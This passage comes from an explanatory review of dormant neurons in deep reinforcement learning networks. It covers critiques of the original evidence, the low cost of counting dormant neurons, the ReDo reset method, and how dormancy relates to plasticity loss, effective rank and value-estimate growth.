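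As evidence, the paper took value networks that had trained for 20 million steps and trained them on an unrelated task, predicting a number from 17 inputs. A network with many dormant neurons learned about as well as a new one, but so did a network that had been trained without activation functions. If that network also had none during the test, it could learn only linear relationships, so the task may have been too easy to reveal lost capacity. The paper also proves that a neuron with zero output has zero gradient, but the proof assumes smoothness, which ReLU lacks. Even where the proof holds, it does not establish whether the zero output or the zero gradient comes first.

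### Why researchers still count dormant neurons

Counting dormant neurons can be useful even if dormancy doesn't fully explain the failure to scale, because it requires much less computation than testing plasticity directly. The count takes one pass through the network on a batch of states. The direct test in the 2023 study used ten new functions with 2,000 updates each, adding 20,000 updates for every 5,000 steps of ordinary training.

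Dormancy also often rises as performance falls. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) found that dead units accumulated in ReLU networks as they lost the ability to learn new tasks, and that methods that kept units from dying significantly reduced this loss of ability. The paper therefore treats dead units as one cause among several, which is compatible with the critique.

The dormancy count also shows which neurons to replace, whereas a low effective rank does not show which redundant neurons to change. In the random-label tests of *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning*, ReDo was among the best methods for networks without normalisation. Most methods improved further when the researchers added normalisation and fixed the size of the weights, but ReDo did not. A dormancy count is therefore more useful in networks without normalisation than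 in the normalised networks that scale best.

Other warning signs can take just as little computation to monitor. An agent already computes its value estimates at every update, and in experiments by Bu and colleagues, these estimates predicted divergence far better than dormancy did. They also tested rules for stopping failing runs early, and a rule based on value growth saved computation on both tasks, while one based on dormancy wasted it.

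### How the explanations relate to dormancy

Faults in value learning could produce dormancy. As value estimates grow, errors get larger and targets move faster, which can push many neurons below zero. Growing values can also make neurons look dormant while they are still active, if a few neurons that carry a large common value raise the layer's average. Weight growth could have a similar effect in a network without normalisation, because it makes the output more sensitive and the updates less stable. The local optima described by He could also produce dormancy, since training would silence the neurons that obstruct the new task.

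Dormancy could cause low effective rank and fading gradients, because dead neurons remove directions from the features and block part of the gradient. But both can also occur without dormancy. Rank fell in networks that Kumar and colleagues had just reinitialised, and some large critics in the MR.Q experiments had collapsed rank but little dormancy. Measuring which change comes first in a growing network would help to show whether dormancy causes the others.

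Other problems can arise even when every neuron is active. They include a shrinking effective learning rate in a normalised network, neurons that duplicate one another or have become linear, uneven singular values, and poor targets from a critic that is too small. Resetting only the dormant neurons would do little to fix these problems.
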